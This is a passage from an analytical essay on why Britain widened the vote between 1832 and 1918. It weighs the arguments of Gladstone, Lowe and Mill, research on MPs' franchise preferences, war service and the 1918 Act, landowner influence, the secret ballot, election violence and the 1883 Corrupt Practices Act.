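The study supports the threat theory's prediction better than its reasoning. That reasoning depends on the poor gaining through taxes, but Rohner and Saia find no rise in public spending. They attribute the calm to local economic growth, estimating that the average extension of the vote raised economic activity by about 15 per cent. That is a very large effect to appear within fourteen months of an election, and it is unclear how the vote could have produced it so quickly.

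## Liberal belief and the debate over working-class voters

Party rivalry explains why Disraeli wanted to outbid the Liberals in 1867, but not why a party could by then take credit for giving votes to working men. One answer is that much of the governing class had come to think it right. If so, the rulers of a dominant state may share power even when nobody forces them to and they gain nothing by it.

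### Gladstone's moral claim

The best evidence for this view comes from 1864, a year with little public pressure for reform. In May, the Liberal MP Edward Baines proposed lowering the borough voting threshold from £10 to £6. Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), spoke in favour of giving more working men the vote. Hansard records him saying that any man was "morally entitled to come within the pale of the Constitution" unless he was personally unfit or a political danger. By Gladstone's count, 49 of every 50 working men had no vote, and he thought those who opposed enfranchising them had to justify their exclusion. When critics objected that working men were not agitating for the vote, he agreed and said Parliament should act before they did.

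The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that Gladstone had "exploded a mine" among the Liberals. According to Carlisle, Gladstone's speech surprised and dismayed his own Prime Minister, Palmerston.

Gladstone based his claim on how working men had behaved. He admired the patience of Lancashire's mill workers, who had lost their work to a cotton shortage during the American Civil War. He thought self-control, respect for order and "regard for superiors" were among the qualities that fitted a man to vote. He also told MPs that a union of skilled engineers had asked him the day before if it could deposit its funds in the government's savings bank. In 1817, by contrast, a London crowd had attacked the Prince Regent's carriage.

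Reformers also took political risks. According to Hansard, Lowe warned his fellow Liberals in March 1866 that many of the new voters held Conservative opinions and would cost them seats. The government pressed on and lost office over the bill. But Gladstone may not have expected the defeat to hurt his party for long. That April, in a speech quoted by Carlisle, he told opponents, "You cannot fight against the future", and predicted that victory would come soon.

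Even in 1864 he spoke only for "a select portion of the working class" and did not claim that all men had an equal right to vote. He was content for working men to make up a third of town voters but conceded, according to Hansard, that fears of class rule would have some basis if they made up two-thirds. He also gave practical reasons for reform, saying that working men usually followed their landlords and employers and were more likely to unite against other classes if Parliament denied them the vote. His principles and his caution both favoured a modest reform, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to him.

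### Lowe's case against

Gladstone defended the new voters as fellow Christians, fathers and taxpayers. In April 1866 Lowe replied that this was equally true of millions of people the bill left out. According to Hansard, he argued that such reasons were either worthless or required votes for everyone. The point was strong, and Gladstone partly gave way to it. In March he had called working men "our own flesh and blood", but by the end of April, Carlisle notes, he denied having meant this as an argument for reform.

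Lowe thought of the vote as a means to good government, and believed Parliament should extend it only if the country would be better governed as a result. He expected it to be governed worse. He asked the Commons whether someone looking for "venality", "ignorance" or "drunkenness" would look at the top of the electorate or the bottom. Lowe, who had once been badly wounded in an election brawl, predicted that poorer voters would first bring more bribery and disorder. Then, once they realised they were a majority, they would use their trade unions to take control.

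He gave the example of the stonemasons' union, which he said had 80,000 members and had just won a nineteen-week strike. Its rules let it fine men who worked faster than their workmates. He defined democracy as "the government of the rich by the poor", and also warned that democracies went to war too readily and abandoned free trade, as Canada, the Australian colony of Victoria and the United States had done.

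Lowe's forecast of what poor voters would want was less sound than his logic. In the town councils Chapman studied, taxes and spending fell as the vote reached poorer men. But few MPs could have known this in 1866. Lowe's beliefs helped to bring down a government of his own party, which shows that conviction could block reform as well as advance it.

New statistics gave Lowe another argument. Gladstone had said in 1864 that working men were less than a tenth of voters, but official returns in 1866 put them at 26 per cent of borough electors. Lowe asked why the government was continuing with a bill meant to end an exclusion that did not exist. Bright replied that officials had miscounted. In one borough, he said, the working-class share fell from 29 per cent to 11 per cent once he removed beersellers, cart owners and tradesmen with assistants. Reformers continued even after the returns contradicted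 Gladstone's figure, which suggests that the numbers had never been their main reason, though that reason could have been either principle or party interest.

### A vote that men had to earn

The philosopher John Stuart Mill was the Liberal MP for Westminster from 1865 to 1868. In April 1866 he told the Commons that the bill was "not a democratic measure", according to Hansard. Conservatives held that Parliament represented classes, not individuals, so Mill asked them to apply their theory to the largest class. He argued that a quarter of the votes in every borough might win working men no seats, because other classes could outvote them. Even if working men chose 200 of the 658 MPs, the rest could defeat those MPs by more than two to one.

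Mill argued that MPs made mistakes they could not see, and that they needed colleagues who knew other ways of life. He doubted that any MP could explain a strike as the strikers understood it. He also expected working-class representatives to press for a school in every parish.

This argument supported giving workers a voice, but not giving every man an equal one. Mill called out "Hear, hear" when Lowe read out a passage from Mill's 1861 book saying that nobody should vote unless they could read, write and do simple arithmetic.

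Bright claimed to speak for people "not allowed to speak for themselves in this House". He too stressed their good conduct, describing the workers of the great cities as peaceful and productive. But he had also encouraged workers to press for the vote themselves, asking trade unionists in 1860 why they did not use their organisations to win political rights. Lowe quoted that speech against him.

Gladstone also chose a £7 threshold out of concern for the balance between classes. By the government's figures, a £6 threshold would have produced 428,000 working-class borough voters against 362,000 others. At £7, working men would remain a minority, with 330,000 votes against 360,000. Lowe thought rising rents would give them a majority within a few years anyway.

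In 1867 the test of whether a man deserved the vote changed from how much rent he paid to how he paid his rates. According to Reviews in History, Saunders's book shows that many MPs saw men who paid their rates themselves as independent and thrifty, and thought men who paid through a landlord lacked both qualities. Some wanted a stricter test. In a speech recorded in Hansard, an MP named Scrope proposed that people in houses worth £4 a year or less should neither pay rates nor vote, arguing that the poorest householders could not understand the questions before electors.

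Parliament then also gave the vote to men who paid their rates through their landlords. Most reformers had argued for giving the vote to men who had proved their character, so their stated beliefs explain a modest reform much better than the broader one that passed.

### Votes for women as a test of conviction

Belief is easier to recognise when acting on it brings no obvious advantage. On 20 May 1867 Mill proposed giving the vote to women who met the same property conditions as men. He said the change would not upset the balance between parties or classes. He also remarked that women "do not hold great meetings in the Parks", so there was no threat behind the proposal.

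Mill applied Gladstone's test to women, asking whether those who ran businesses, managed estates and paid taxes were unfit to vote, or whether anyone feared they would start a revolution. He argued that it was unjust to withhold from one person, without good reason, what Parliament gave to another, but he did not claim that voting was an abstract right.

According to Rix (2025), in *‘The only really important public service I performed’*, 75 MPs supported Mill on women's suffrage and 196 opposed him, including Gladstone. Most of Mill's supporters were Liberals, but a dozen were Conservatives. Bright voted with Mill but voted against women's suffrage in 1876. Hodgkinson, whose amendment had opened the vote to poorer tenants three days earlier, also supported Mill.

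Without a threat or a clear party advantage behind the principle, just over a quarter of the MPs who voted supported it. The others may have been equally sincere in believing that politics was not women's business, but few were willing to apply Gladstone's test to everyone who could pass it. MPs conceded more when less power was at stake. Bright's brother Jacob secured the municipal vote for women in 1869, but his bill to give them the parliamentary vote failed the next year.

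### Measuring what MPs wanted

Basu and colleagues tried to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to have the vote, using 300 Commons divisions (votes) on franchise reform between 1830 and 1918. For 34 of these, they worked out what share of men could already vote and what share could if the proposal passed. They assumed that an MP would vote for whichever share was closer to the one he wanted.

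In July 1839, for example, 19.4 per cent of men could vote, and the Chartists' demands would have raised this to about 99 per cent. The midpoint is 59.2 per cent, so an MP who voted for the petition wanted more than that share of men to have the vote, and one who voted against it wanted less.

To compare MPs who served decades apart, Basu and colleagues inferred how some would have voted in divisions before or after their time. An MP who opposed the 1839 petition wanted a share below 59.2 per cent, so he would also have opposed a 1909 bill for universal male suffrage, whose halfway point was 79.35 per cent. An MP who opposed the 1909 bill might have voted either way in 1839, so the researchers inferred no 1839 vote for him. A statistical model then combined the real and inferred votes into a single preferred share for each MP.

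From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals wanted a franchise more than 50 percentage points wider than Conservatives did, after allowing for other differences between them. The gap could reflect a sincere belief in a wider franchise or an expectation that the new voters would support the Liberals, which is Basu and colleagues' explanation. Berlinski and Dewan found no clear Liberal gain in 1868, but that does not settle the matter, because MPs had to vote on what they expected to happen. Party loyalty may also add to the gap, although the estimates of how wide a franchise MPs wanted still predict their votes after allowing for party and for how often each MP rebelled.

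MPs of both parties wanted a narrower franchise if earnings in their constituencies were more unequal. An earlier version of the paper by Basu and colleagues estimates that MPs' support for a wider franchise was about 10 points lower in a highly unequal constituency than in a highly equal one. The later version puts the gap at 10 to 20 points, depending on the method, with a main estimate of 9 for Liberals and 13 for Conservatives. Basu and colleagues reason that poor voters in unequal places would demand higher taxes on the rich, which would put off an MP's existing supporters.

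That looks more like self-interest than conviction, since a man's fitness to vote does not depend on what his neighbours earn. But an MP for a sharply divided town may have sincerely thought less of its workers, or its voters may have preferred candidates who did so.

Belief is a more plausible explanation for the differences among Liberals. Around 1867 the middle half of the party's MPs wanted anywhere from about 40 per cent to over 80 per cent of men to vote. The party's prospects cannot easily explain this range, since these MPs all belonged to the same party. Inequality explains only a small part of it, and being a landowner lowered an MP's preferred share by only about 3 percentage points. Some of the rest may reflect conviction, though some probably comes from errors in the estimates or local interests that they miss.

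The method is seriously limited as a test of belief because it assigns each MP one preference for his whole career, so it cannot detect a change of mind. Gladstone, who had opposed the first Reform Act as a young man, told the Commons in 1866 that conviction had changed his views, but the estimates cannot show whether that was true.

Conservative MPs' preferences suggest that the party did not pass the 1867 Reform Act out of belief in a wider franchise. Until after 1906, at least three-quarters of them wanted a smaller franchise than the one their party had created.

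### Why belief does not explain the timing

Acemoglu and Robinson object that changing values do not explain why reform came when it did. The estimates give their objection some support. In the 1850s the median Liberal already wanted more than 60 per cent of men to vote, yet no reform passed until 1867.

Party leaders may have caused part of the delay. Basu and colleagues find that the Liberal leadership was more cautious than most Liberal MPs and used its control of parliamentary business to hold up reform, even when a majority of the Commons favoured it. Palmerston's death may therefore have affected the timing more than any shift in opinion.

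Defenders of the belief theory can also reply that politicians' convictions decide which responses to pressure they will consider. In his 1864 speech, for example, Gladstone said that the governing class after 1815 had come to see the masses as natural enemies of the law. When bad harvests led to riots, ministers used spies, restricted the press and suspended habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without trial. Gladstone wanted to prevent unrest by giving some working men the vote, which those ministers would hardly have considered.

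This reply is plausible but hard to test, because workers' behaviour had changed along with politicians' beliefs. Gladstone said that strikes had become less violent and that working men had begun to trust Parliament. Ministers in the 1860s may have been readier to share power simply because doing so seemed less dangerous.

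## The vote as a return for taxes and military service, to 1918

According to the exchange theory, rulers offer the vote to people whose taxes or military service they cannot do without. The worry that dominant states turn oligarchic rests on the same reasoning. Politicians may also extend the vote out of conviction or party rivalry, even to people from whom they need nothing.

### Why soldiers might insist on the vote

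*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) models a country in which a rich elite governs and poorer citizens do the fighting. The government can force men into the army, but fighting hard is dangerous, and the authorities catch only some of those who shirk. Soldiers therefore need something to lose, which in the model is a share of future government payments.

As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite will be tempted to stop paying once the danger has passed. But if it breaks a promise, the citizens will not fight hard in the next war and the country will lose. The elite fears this most just after a war, when another is likely, so it will keep a promise to extend the vote as soon as the fighting ends. It has to keep that promise only once, because the new voters then set taxes themselves, whereas it would have to keep a promise of payments every year, even when war seemed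 remote.

In the invented society used earlier, each rich person earns 6 per period, or 5.2 under democracy. Suppose that the chance of war is 50 per cent just after a war and 5 per cent in a settled peace, and that soldiers will fight hard only if promised nearly the maximum the tax can raise. Keeping either promise then costs each rich person about 0.8 per period for ever, which is worth about 8 today. The table shows what a rich person would expect to lose by breaking a promise.

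| Share of income lost for ever after a defeat | Loss from breaking a promise just after a war | Loss from breaking a promise in settled peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.7 | No concession |
| 30% | 9.6 | 5.0 | The vote |
| 60% | 19.1 | 10.1 | Payments without the vote |

If defeat would cost 30 per cent of income, the rich will keep a promise to extend the vote after the war, but they would stop any payments to soldiers once peace was settled. Soldiers therefore believe only the promise of the vote. If defeat would cost 60 per cent, soldiers can trust the rich to keep paying them, and the rich keep power.

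Ticchi and Vindigni use this result to explain why Germany got a welfare state before it got democracy. Prussia, which later led German unification, had no natural frontiers. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, it abolished serfdom and adopted conscription. In the 1880s Germany introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance. Britain, as an island, had less to fear from defeat, so its soldiers needed the vote as a reason to fight.

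But Ticchi and Vindigni infer mainly from geography how much each country stood to lose, which makes the explanation hard to test. Germany's rulers also departed from the prediction when the danger was greatest. In 1917 the Kaiser promised Prussians an equal vote after the First World War.

The broader idea that military service wins people the vote has better support. The historian Alexander Keyssar, whom Ticchi and Vindigni quote, found that nearly all the major extensions of the vote in the United States came during or soon after wars. The Union general William Sherman said of black soldiers in the Civil War that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot".

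### Whether soldiers' votes brought higher taxes on the rich

The model assumes that men who have fought will use their votes to tax the rich. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass war creates demand for such taxes, because people want the wealthy to bear a fairer share of the burden. In a passage quoted by Michigan Radio, they limit the argument to wars in which a large part of the population has to fight. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where the elite lacks the resources to resist.

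Britain after 1918 provides a more direct test. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, traced the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers killed in the First World War and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each of 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point in that rate, left-wing parties gained about half a point of the vote in the elections of 1918 to 1935. MPs for the worst-hit constituencies were also more likely to support taxes that fell more heavily on the rich, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives.

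War debt also raised taxes, as Tchaouchev accepts, but the whole country owed the debt, so it cannot easily explain differences between constituencies. The study supports the assumption that voters would seek compensation for the war, but it does not show that soldiers fought harder because they expected it.

### Three Reform Acts without a mass army

Ticchi and Vindigni say that their theory applies only to mass conscript armies. Britain had no such army when it passed the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884. It relied on its navy and a small volunteer army, and fought no war as large as the one against Napoleon. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute the three Acts to fear of revolution and conflict within the elite.

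Armies of millions were impractical for much of this period. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, a very large army would soon have eaten all the food within reach. Armies grew markedly after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and shrank after about 1970, as missiles allowed accurate strikes from a distance. The French Revolution of 1789, often credited with inventing the nation in arms, had no clear effect on army size across these countries.

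By 1867 Britain had the railways to support a mass army but chose not to raise one. When it went to war with Russia in 1854, the government dropped the reform bill it had just introduced. Military need therefore cannot explain why Britain widened the vote during its supremacy. If supremacy spared Britain from conscription, it removed one reason for reform, but Parliament widened the vote for other reasons.

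### Taxpayers and the vote

Taxation seems more closely tied to the vote, because the Acts of 1832 and 1867 both made paying rates a condition of the new borough vote. This rule served mainly to exclude people. Householders owed the rates whether or not they could vote, so Parliament was not granting the vote in return for new revenue. According to Ticchi and Vindigni, other European states similarly required voters to pay a minimum amount of direct tax.

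The income tax of 1842 is a better test, because the government did need the money. Sir Robert Peel's Conservative ministry introduced it to close a deficit, charging about 3 per cent on incomes above £150 a year. That spring, the Commons rejected the second Chartist petition, which included a threat of tax resistance. Peel got the tax without widening the franchise, probably because most men who earned enough to pay it could already vote.

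The exchange theory may still help to explain the 1832 Act if the vote came first and made property owners more willing to accept new taxes. Cox and colleagues make this argument about the police. It does not extend to the working men who gained the vote in 1867 and 1884, because few of them earned enough to pay income tax.

Working men did pay duties on everyday goods such as tea and sugar, and reformers argued that those who paid should help to choose the government. Lowe's objection applied here too, since women and millions of men without the vote also paid these duties. In 1867 MPs dropped Disraeli's proposal to give direct taxpayers a second vote. Reformers found it useful to argue that paying taxes earned a man the vote, but Parliament never applied that principle consistently.

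### Soldiers without a vote

The exchange theory fits the First World War much better. Britain relied on volunteers until January 1916, when Parliament approved conscription for unmarried men aged 18 to 41, and it extended this to married men in May. According to UK Vote 100's *The Burning Question* (2017), about 40 per cent of men had been unable to vote before the war, so the state was now forcing many men without a vote to fight.

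Men without the vote may also have been slower to volunteer. Basu and colleagues cite figures showing that 28 per cent of the pre-war workforce in manufacturing had joined up by April 1916, compared with more than 40 per cent in finance, commerce and the professions, where men were more likely to have the vote. However, the war effort also needed men in the factories, which could account for much of the gap.

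Even men who had the vote could lose it by serving. The electoral register predated the war and depended on where people lived, and millions had since left home to fight or make munitions. In August 1916 the Liberal Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, proposed a new register that would protect these men's existing rights without giving anyone else the vote. Will Thorne, a Labour MP, interrupted him: "If they are fit to fight they are fit to vote". Hansard (1916) also records the Unionist Sir Edward Carson arguing that men who risked being shot had a better claim to the vote than anyone else, whatever their property or residence.

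Asquith replied that if soldiers had earned the vote by serving the state, so had munitions workers and women. Women's representatives had told him they would accept the existing rules, but would press their own claim if Parliament admitted a new class of voters because of war service. He called their case "unanswerable" and gave it as a reason for leaving the franchise unchanged until the war ended.

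MPs would not accept a register on those terms, so Asquith asked the Speaker of the Commons, James Lowther, to chair a conference of MPs and peers from all parties. It met from October 1916 to January 1917 and agreed 37 resolutions, 34 of them unanimously. In March 1917 Asquith, by then out of office, asked the Commons to legislate on them at once.

A Conservative MP named Salter objected, wanting to enfranchise every serviceman as soon as the war ended but put off wider reform. Hansard records his complaint that Asquith's demand came "under no compulsion of military necessity". He had a point, since the army already had its conscripts and Parliament had promised them nothing when it called them up. But when Parliament extended conscription in 1918 to Ireland, where nationalists wanted self-government in return, the government never managed to enforce it.

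### The terms of the 1918 Act

The UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act* (1918) increased the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. Its main terms were as follows.

| Group | Condition for the vote |
|---|---|
| Men | Aged 21, with six months' residence or business premises worth £10 a year |
| Men who served in the war | Aged 19, with a qualifying period of one month |
| Women | Aged 30, and either occupying a home, or land worth £5 a year, or married to a man who did; graduates qualified separately |
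| Conscientious objectors | No vote during the war or for five years after it, unless they had done approved war work |

Men no longer had to pay rates to qualify for the vote, and people who received poor relief could now vote. Most men qualified through residence rather than military service, so a man who had spent the war in an office qualified on the same terms as a munitions worker.

Two provisions of the 1918 Act did tie the vote to service. A soldier could vote at 19, although the army could conscript him at 18. The Act also barred conscientious objectors from voting if they had been exempted from all military service or imprisoned for refusing orders. Some of these men would have qualified under the old rules, so Parliament took away an existing right in the same Act that made the largest extension of the vote in British history. The ban fits the idea that people earn the vote by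 serving the state and can lose it by refusing to serve.

### How the war moved Conservative MPs

Basu and colleagues find that the war changed how Conservative MPs voted on the franchise. Of the English and Welsh Conservatives who had opposed a bill for universal male suffrage in 1909, 54.5 per cent supported Asquith's motion in March 1917. In June, 83.3 per cent supported the clause that gave men the vote. The figures for Conservatives first elected after 1910 were similar, so the change did not come from a new generation of MPs.

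Basu and colleagues' estimates of how wide a franchise each MP wanted also predicted votes less well over time, accounting for almost 80 per cent of the variation between MPs in June 1914 but only about 50 per cent in June 1917. When Basu and colleagues left out the wartime votes, the apparent softening of Conservative opinion after 1906 disappeared.

They conclude that the war made it riskier to exclude people, because the government needed their effort and feared unrest. Revolution had toppled the Russian Tsar a few weeks before Asquith's motion, and Britain had a wave of strikes that spring. We cannot tell from the votes how much support came from gratitude to soldiers and how much from fear of what they might do if Parliament refused them. Some Conservatives may also have voted for the Conference's compromise as a whole because it kept a second vote for some businessmen and graduates.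 The war clearly made them readier to accept universal male suffrage, but the exchange theory offers only one possible reason.

### The women who did the war work

Ticchi and Vindigni interpret the women's vote as a return for war work, and politicians at the time often spoke of it that way. In an August 1916 speech, reproduced in the University of Liverpool's *This Week's War*, the Minister of Munitions said women had "earned by hard work" their civil rights. Asquith, who had opposed votes for women throughout his career, asked the Commons in March 1917, "How could we have carried on the War without them?"

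One objection to seeing the vote as a return for war service is that many of the women in the munitions factories were under 30, and the 1918 Act did not give them the vote. Even among those serving in France, a soldier of 19 could vote but a Red Cross nurse of 29 could not. In November 1917 an MP proposed giving the vote to women aged 19 or over who had served overseas, but the Act did not include this.

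The age limit of 30 for women had more to do with the number of women than with service. According to UK Parliament's *Votes for Women at the Speaker's Conference*, members of the Conference agreed by 15 votes to 6 that some women should have the vote, but rejected equal terms with men by 12 to 10. Asquith said they had partly wanted to avoid a female majority. One MP calculated that there had been 1.4 million more women than men when the war began, and that deaths and emigration would raise the difference to about 2.3 million. According to Hansard, even an opponent of votes for most women called the limit "absolutely arbitrary and illogical".

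War work therefore does not explain which women got the vote, but it probably helps to explain why any did, since it gave opponents such as Asquith a respectable reason to change their minds. His other reasons included the end of the suffragettes' violent campaign, which meant that nobody could accuse Parliament of giving in to force, and women's interest in how industry would be reorganised after the war. The younger women whose labour the government had badly needed during the war did not get the vote until 1928, ten years after it ended.

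## How much power landowners kept, and what secret voting changed

Until 1872, Britons had to vote in public, and many of the men who gained the vote rented a farm or a house from someone who cared how they voted. Theories about why politicians extended the vote mostly assume that these men could use it as they liked, but D. C. Moore argued that the 1832 Act strengthened the landed class because landlords could influence their tenants' votes. If that stayed true throughout the century, Britain was still an oligarchy after three Reform Acts, and its example is poor evidence that dominant states share power.

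### Landowners in Parliament and the cabinet

Landed families kept a large share of the seats for half a century after the first Act. *Did the political establishment change after 1830?*, a post by the history blogger richardjohnbr (2011), compiles counts by several historians. In the Parliament of 1833, 217 MPs, about a third of the Commons, were baronets (holders of a hereditary title below the peerage) or sons of peers. In 1880 there were still 170. Landowners' share of cabinet posts also fell slowly.

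| Period | Men who held cabinet office | Landowners among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1830–68 | 103 | 68 (66%) |
| 1868–86 | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| 1886–1914 | 101 | 49 (49%) |

The first row counts only major landowners, so the real decline may have been somewhat steeper.

In December 1868, just after the first election under household suffrage, The Spectator's *Talk About the House of Commons* counted 210 close relatives of peers among the new MPs, only a dozen or so fewer than before. Britain, the world's leading industrial country, had elected fewer than 130 manufacturers, merchants and tradesmen.

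These totals do not show whether reform had any effect, since aristocrats might have been gaining or losing power anyway. *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) tested the effect of the 1867 Act, using the sudden jump in the electorate to separate the influence of the new voters from lasting differences between constituencies. If the new voters, who were unskilled townsmen, had wanted fewer aristocrats in power, aristocrats should have lost most where those voters were most numerous. The study found no effect on the aristocracy's political role. This supports a claim made in 1928 by the political theorist Harold Laski, who had found that 182 of the 306 people to hold cabinet office since 1801 were sons of the nobility.

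The result mainly concerns the towns, where the 1867 Act added most voters, but landowners were strongest in the counties. Abolishing constituencies seems to have weakened established families more than adding voters did. *Unbreakable legacies* finds that these families lost their hold on politics where Parliament abolished the smallest constituencies in 1885.

### What kept them there

The extra county seats of 1832 helped landowners because many of the £50 tenants who gained the vote there were tenants at will, who had no lease and could be evicted at short notice. The Marquess of Chandos, a Tory, had added the £50 tenants to the Bill against the government's wishes.

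Landowners also kept influence in the boroughs. Salmon notes that many "pocket" boroughs, each controlled by a patron, survived the Act. Parliament preserved about fifty other small boroughs by extending their boundaries into the countryside, which brought in farmers and villagers. Moore thought ministers did this to create electorates that would defer to the local gentry, but they may simply have needed the support of wavering MPs.

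Many electors had no chance to defy anyone because only one side put up candidates. But Berlinski and Dewan found that the 1867 Act made contests more common in the boroughs.

Even if voters chose a hostile Commons, the House of Lords could reject any of its bills until 1911. O'Grady describes how Victorian peers struggled to block enough bills to be more than a rubber stamp, but not so many that the public might decide to do without them. They resisted the admission of Jews to Parliament for years, and in 1871 they rejected a bill for the secret ballot. The main check on them was the Crown's power to create new peers, which had worked in 1832.

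### The Corn Laws and party voting

Yet in 1846 a Parliament full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain that had kept food prices and farm rents high. Of the 166 heads of landowning families who sat in the Parliament of 1841–47, only 26 had active business interests, and only six of those were manufacturers. Aidt and Franck count repeal among the later reforms that the 1832 Act set in motion. Manchester, which had no MPs before 1832, was the centre of the campaign for repeal.

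Peel, the Prime Minister, carried the repeal of the Corn Laws against most of his own party and with his opponents' votes. Repeal shows that MPs' social background is an unreliable guide to what they will do. It is weaker evidence that voters were free of their landlords' influence, because most tenant farmers also wanted to keep the grain duties.

Similarly, after the 1867 Reform Act, the Spectator expected landed MPs to defend the sale of army commissions, which reserved most officers' posts for men with money. But Gladstone's government abolished the practice in 1871, using a royal warrant after the Lords resisted.

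Poll books, which listed how each man had voted, are more direct evidence. Most constituencies elected two members, so most electors had two votes and could give one to each party. Using poll books, Phillips and Wetherell (1995), in *The Great Reform Act of 1832 and the Political Modernization of England*, found that after 1832 electors were much more likely to give both votes to one party and to stay with it at later elections.

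Historians disagree about when party began to decide how people voted. H. J. Hanham, quoted in Cox's *The Development of Party Voting* (1984), described electoral history from 1832 to 1885 as "largely the history of electoral influence", meaning the personal influence of candidates and local elites. *Victorian Voting* (Dewan, Meriläinen and Tukiainen, 2019) traced individual electors through poll books and found that most of the shift to party voting had happened by 1867, largely among working-class voters.

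Poll books don't show whether a tenant who gave both votes to his landlord's party did so freely. But few working men had a county vote before 1884, so the change among them probably reflects opinion in the towns. Salmon also finds that after 1832 MPs spoke more in debates and reported to meetings of their constituents, and Parliament began to publish how they voted. This made MPs more answerable to electors, but landlords could still use the poll books to hold their tenants to account for their votes.

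### How public voting worked

Before 1872 an elector told the presiding officer which candidates he supported, and the officer wrote it down, as Wychavon District Council's guide to ballot secrecy explains. Candidates' agents and a crowd often stood listening, and a printer or local newspaper might later publish the full list of votes. Hutchison (2022), in *The Secret Ballot*, gives the example of George Abel of Northgate Street, Bury St Edmunds. In 1868 Abel used only one of his two votes, for Edward Greene, and anyone who bought the list could learn his choice and his street.

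A landlord could therefore check whether his tenants had voted as he wished and evict those who had not. An employer could dismiss a workman, and a rich customer could take his business to another shop. In most cases the threat was probably enough. Public voting also made bribery safer, because the briber could see whether he had got the vote he paid for. In towns with only a few hundred voters, thugs could pick out individuals. At Hertford in 1832, they attacked one poor voter about six times in two weeks.

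Some tenants voted against their landlords anyway. The Spectator reported that in 1868 the tenants of Wales had "broken into angry revolt". Some Welsh landlords evicted tenants for voting against them. The evictions strengthened the case for secret voting, which had been one of the six points of the People's Charter thirty years earlier.

### The Ballot Act of 1872

Parliament introduced secret voting at all parliamentary and local elections in July 1872. The voter now marked a printed paper behind a screen, folded it and put it in a locked box. Each paper had a number on the back that matched a counterfoil, on which an official wrote the voter's electoral register number. A court investigating fraud could trace a vote this way, but a landlord could not. The main gap in secrecy was that a man who could not read had to tell the presiding officer his choice in front of the candidates' agents.

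The secret ballot reduced intimidation more clearly than bribery, according to Rix (2024), in *Tackling the problem of electoral corruption*. A briber could no longer check how a man had voted, but he could still pay supporters to turn out or buy drinks for a whole street. Groom's *The Conduct of Parliamentary Elections in Kidderminster* found that corruption in Kidderminster, a carpet-making town in Worcestershire, was at its worst in the 1865 and 1874 campaigns of one candidate, Albert Grant. The 1874 campaign took place under the secret ballot.

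### Why election violence rose

Blaxill, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Electoral Violence in England and Wales, 1832–1914*, found that violence was at its worst in the years after the 1867 Act, although reformers had expected secret voting to make elections more peaceful. The team used machine learning to search 1.3 million newspaper articles, and research assistants checked the results. Cowley, in *The Professor Will See You Now*, gives the team's totals for four general elections.

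| General election | Riots | Other violent incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 39 | About 300 | 17 |
| 1874 and 1880 together | 61 | About 400 | 13 |
| 1885 | 27 | Over 360 | 5 |

Politicians organised much of this violence. It was more common in marginal seats and often involved "roughs", men whom parties hired to break up meetings or frighten voters.

Hutchison thinks the secret ballot changed the kind of violence parties used, but does not blame it for the increase in violence. Parties could no longer identify which individuals had voted against them, so they tried to keep whole neighbourhoods from voting. In Birmingham in 1880, hired roughs pretended to be special constables and blocked the entrance to a polling station in Ladywood. Conservatives had targeted stations in areas that leaned Liberal, and elsewhere supporters of both parties targeted stations in areas that favoured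 their opponents.

Newspapers were also more likely to report a fight outside a polling station than a threat to one man at home, so the counts probably miss more of the earlier violence than of the later violence. Hutchison adds that after 1870 there were more polling stations and political meetings where fights could start.

The finding can be reconciled with *Ballot or Bullet*, in which Marcucci, Rohner and Saia conclude that the wider franchise reduced violence. They counted violence in ordinary months as well as at elections, and a town could become calmer for most of the year while its parties still hired roughs for polling day. The violence of 1880 suggests that landlords and employers had lost some of their hold, since parties had little reason to pay roughs to block voters they could already control.

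### The 1883 Act and its penalties

The general election of 1880 showed how much bribery had survived two Reform Acts and the ballot. Since 1868, judges rather than committees of MPs had tried election petitions, which were legal challenges to a result (Rix, 2018, *Tackling electoral corruption*). Judges unseated 18 MPs for corruption after the election. Royal commissions then investigated eight of the worst constituencies and named 9,000 people as guilty. In Gloucester they included well over a third of the electors, and one councillor had personally handed out £1,382 in bribes. Some of the guilty were magistrates, mayors and manufacturers.

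Candidates declared spending of £1.7 million in 1880, but contemporaries thought the true figure was between £2 million and £3 million. Some of the money went on bribes, paid as wages to clerks and messengers who did no work.

The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883 limited each candidate's spending for the first time. According to Seager's guide from that year, *The Corrupt Practices Act, 1883*, a candidate could spend £350 in a borough with up to 2,000 electors. In a larger borough, the limit was £380 plus £30 for every full thousand electors above 2,000, which came to £620 for 10,000 electors. An English or Scottish county of that size had a limit of £1,190. The limits excluded personal expenses and the returning officer's charges.

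Each candidate had to name an election agent, who handled nearly all payments and had to submit accounts with receipts within 35 days. The Act banned paying for voters' transport to the poll, which had cost candidates £273,000 in 1880. The table lists the main penalties, from UK Parliament's *Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act 1883* and Seager's guide.

| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Bribing voters, giving them food and drink for their votes, or threatening them | Up to a year in prison or a £200 fine; no vote or public office for seven years |
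| The same, by a candidate's agents | Candidate loses the seat and cannot stand there for seven years |
| The same, by the candidate personally | Candidate loses the seat, can never stand there again, and cannot sit in the Commons at all for seven years |
| Knowingly spending over the limit | A fine of up to £100; no vote in that constituency for five years |

The rule on agents was severe because, as Seager explains, anyone who worked for a candidate's election with the candidate's knowledge could count as an agent, paid or not. An MP could therefore lose the seat because of something an overeager volunteer did.

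The Act also made it an offence to threaten a voter with "temporal or spiritual injury". Seager took temporal injury to include eviction, dismissal and the withdrawal of custom. The secret ballot had already made it hard for a landlord to find out how a tenant voted, and a landlord who threatened a tenant over his vote now risked prison.

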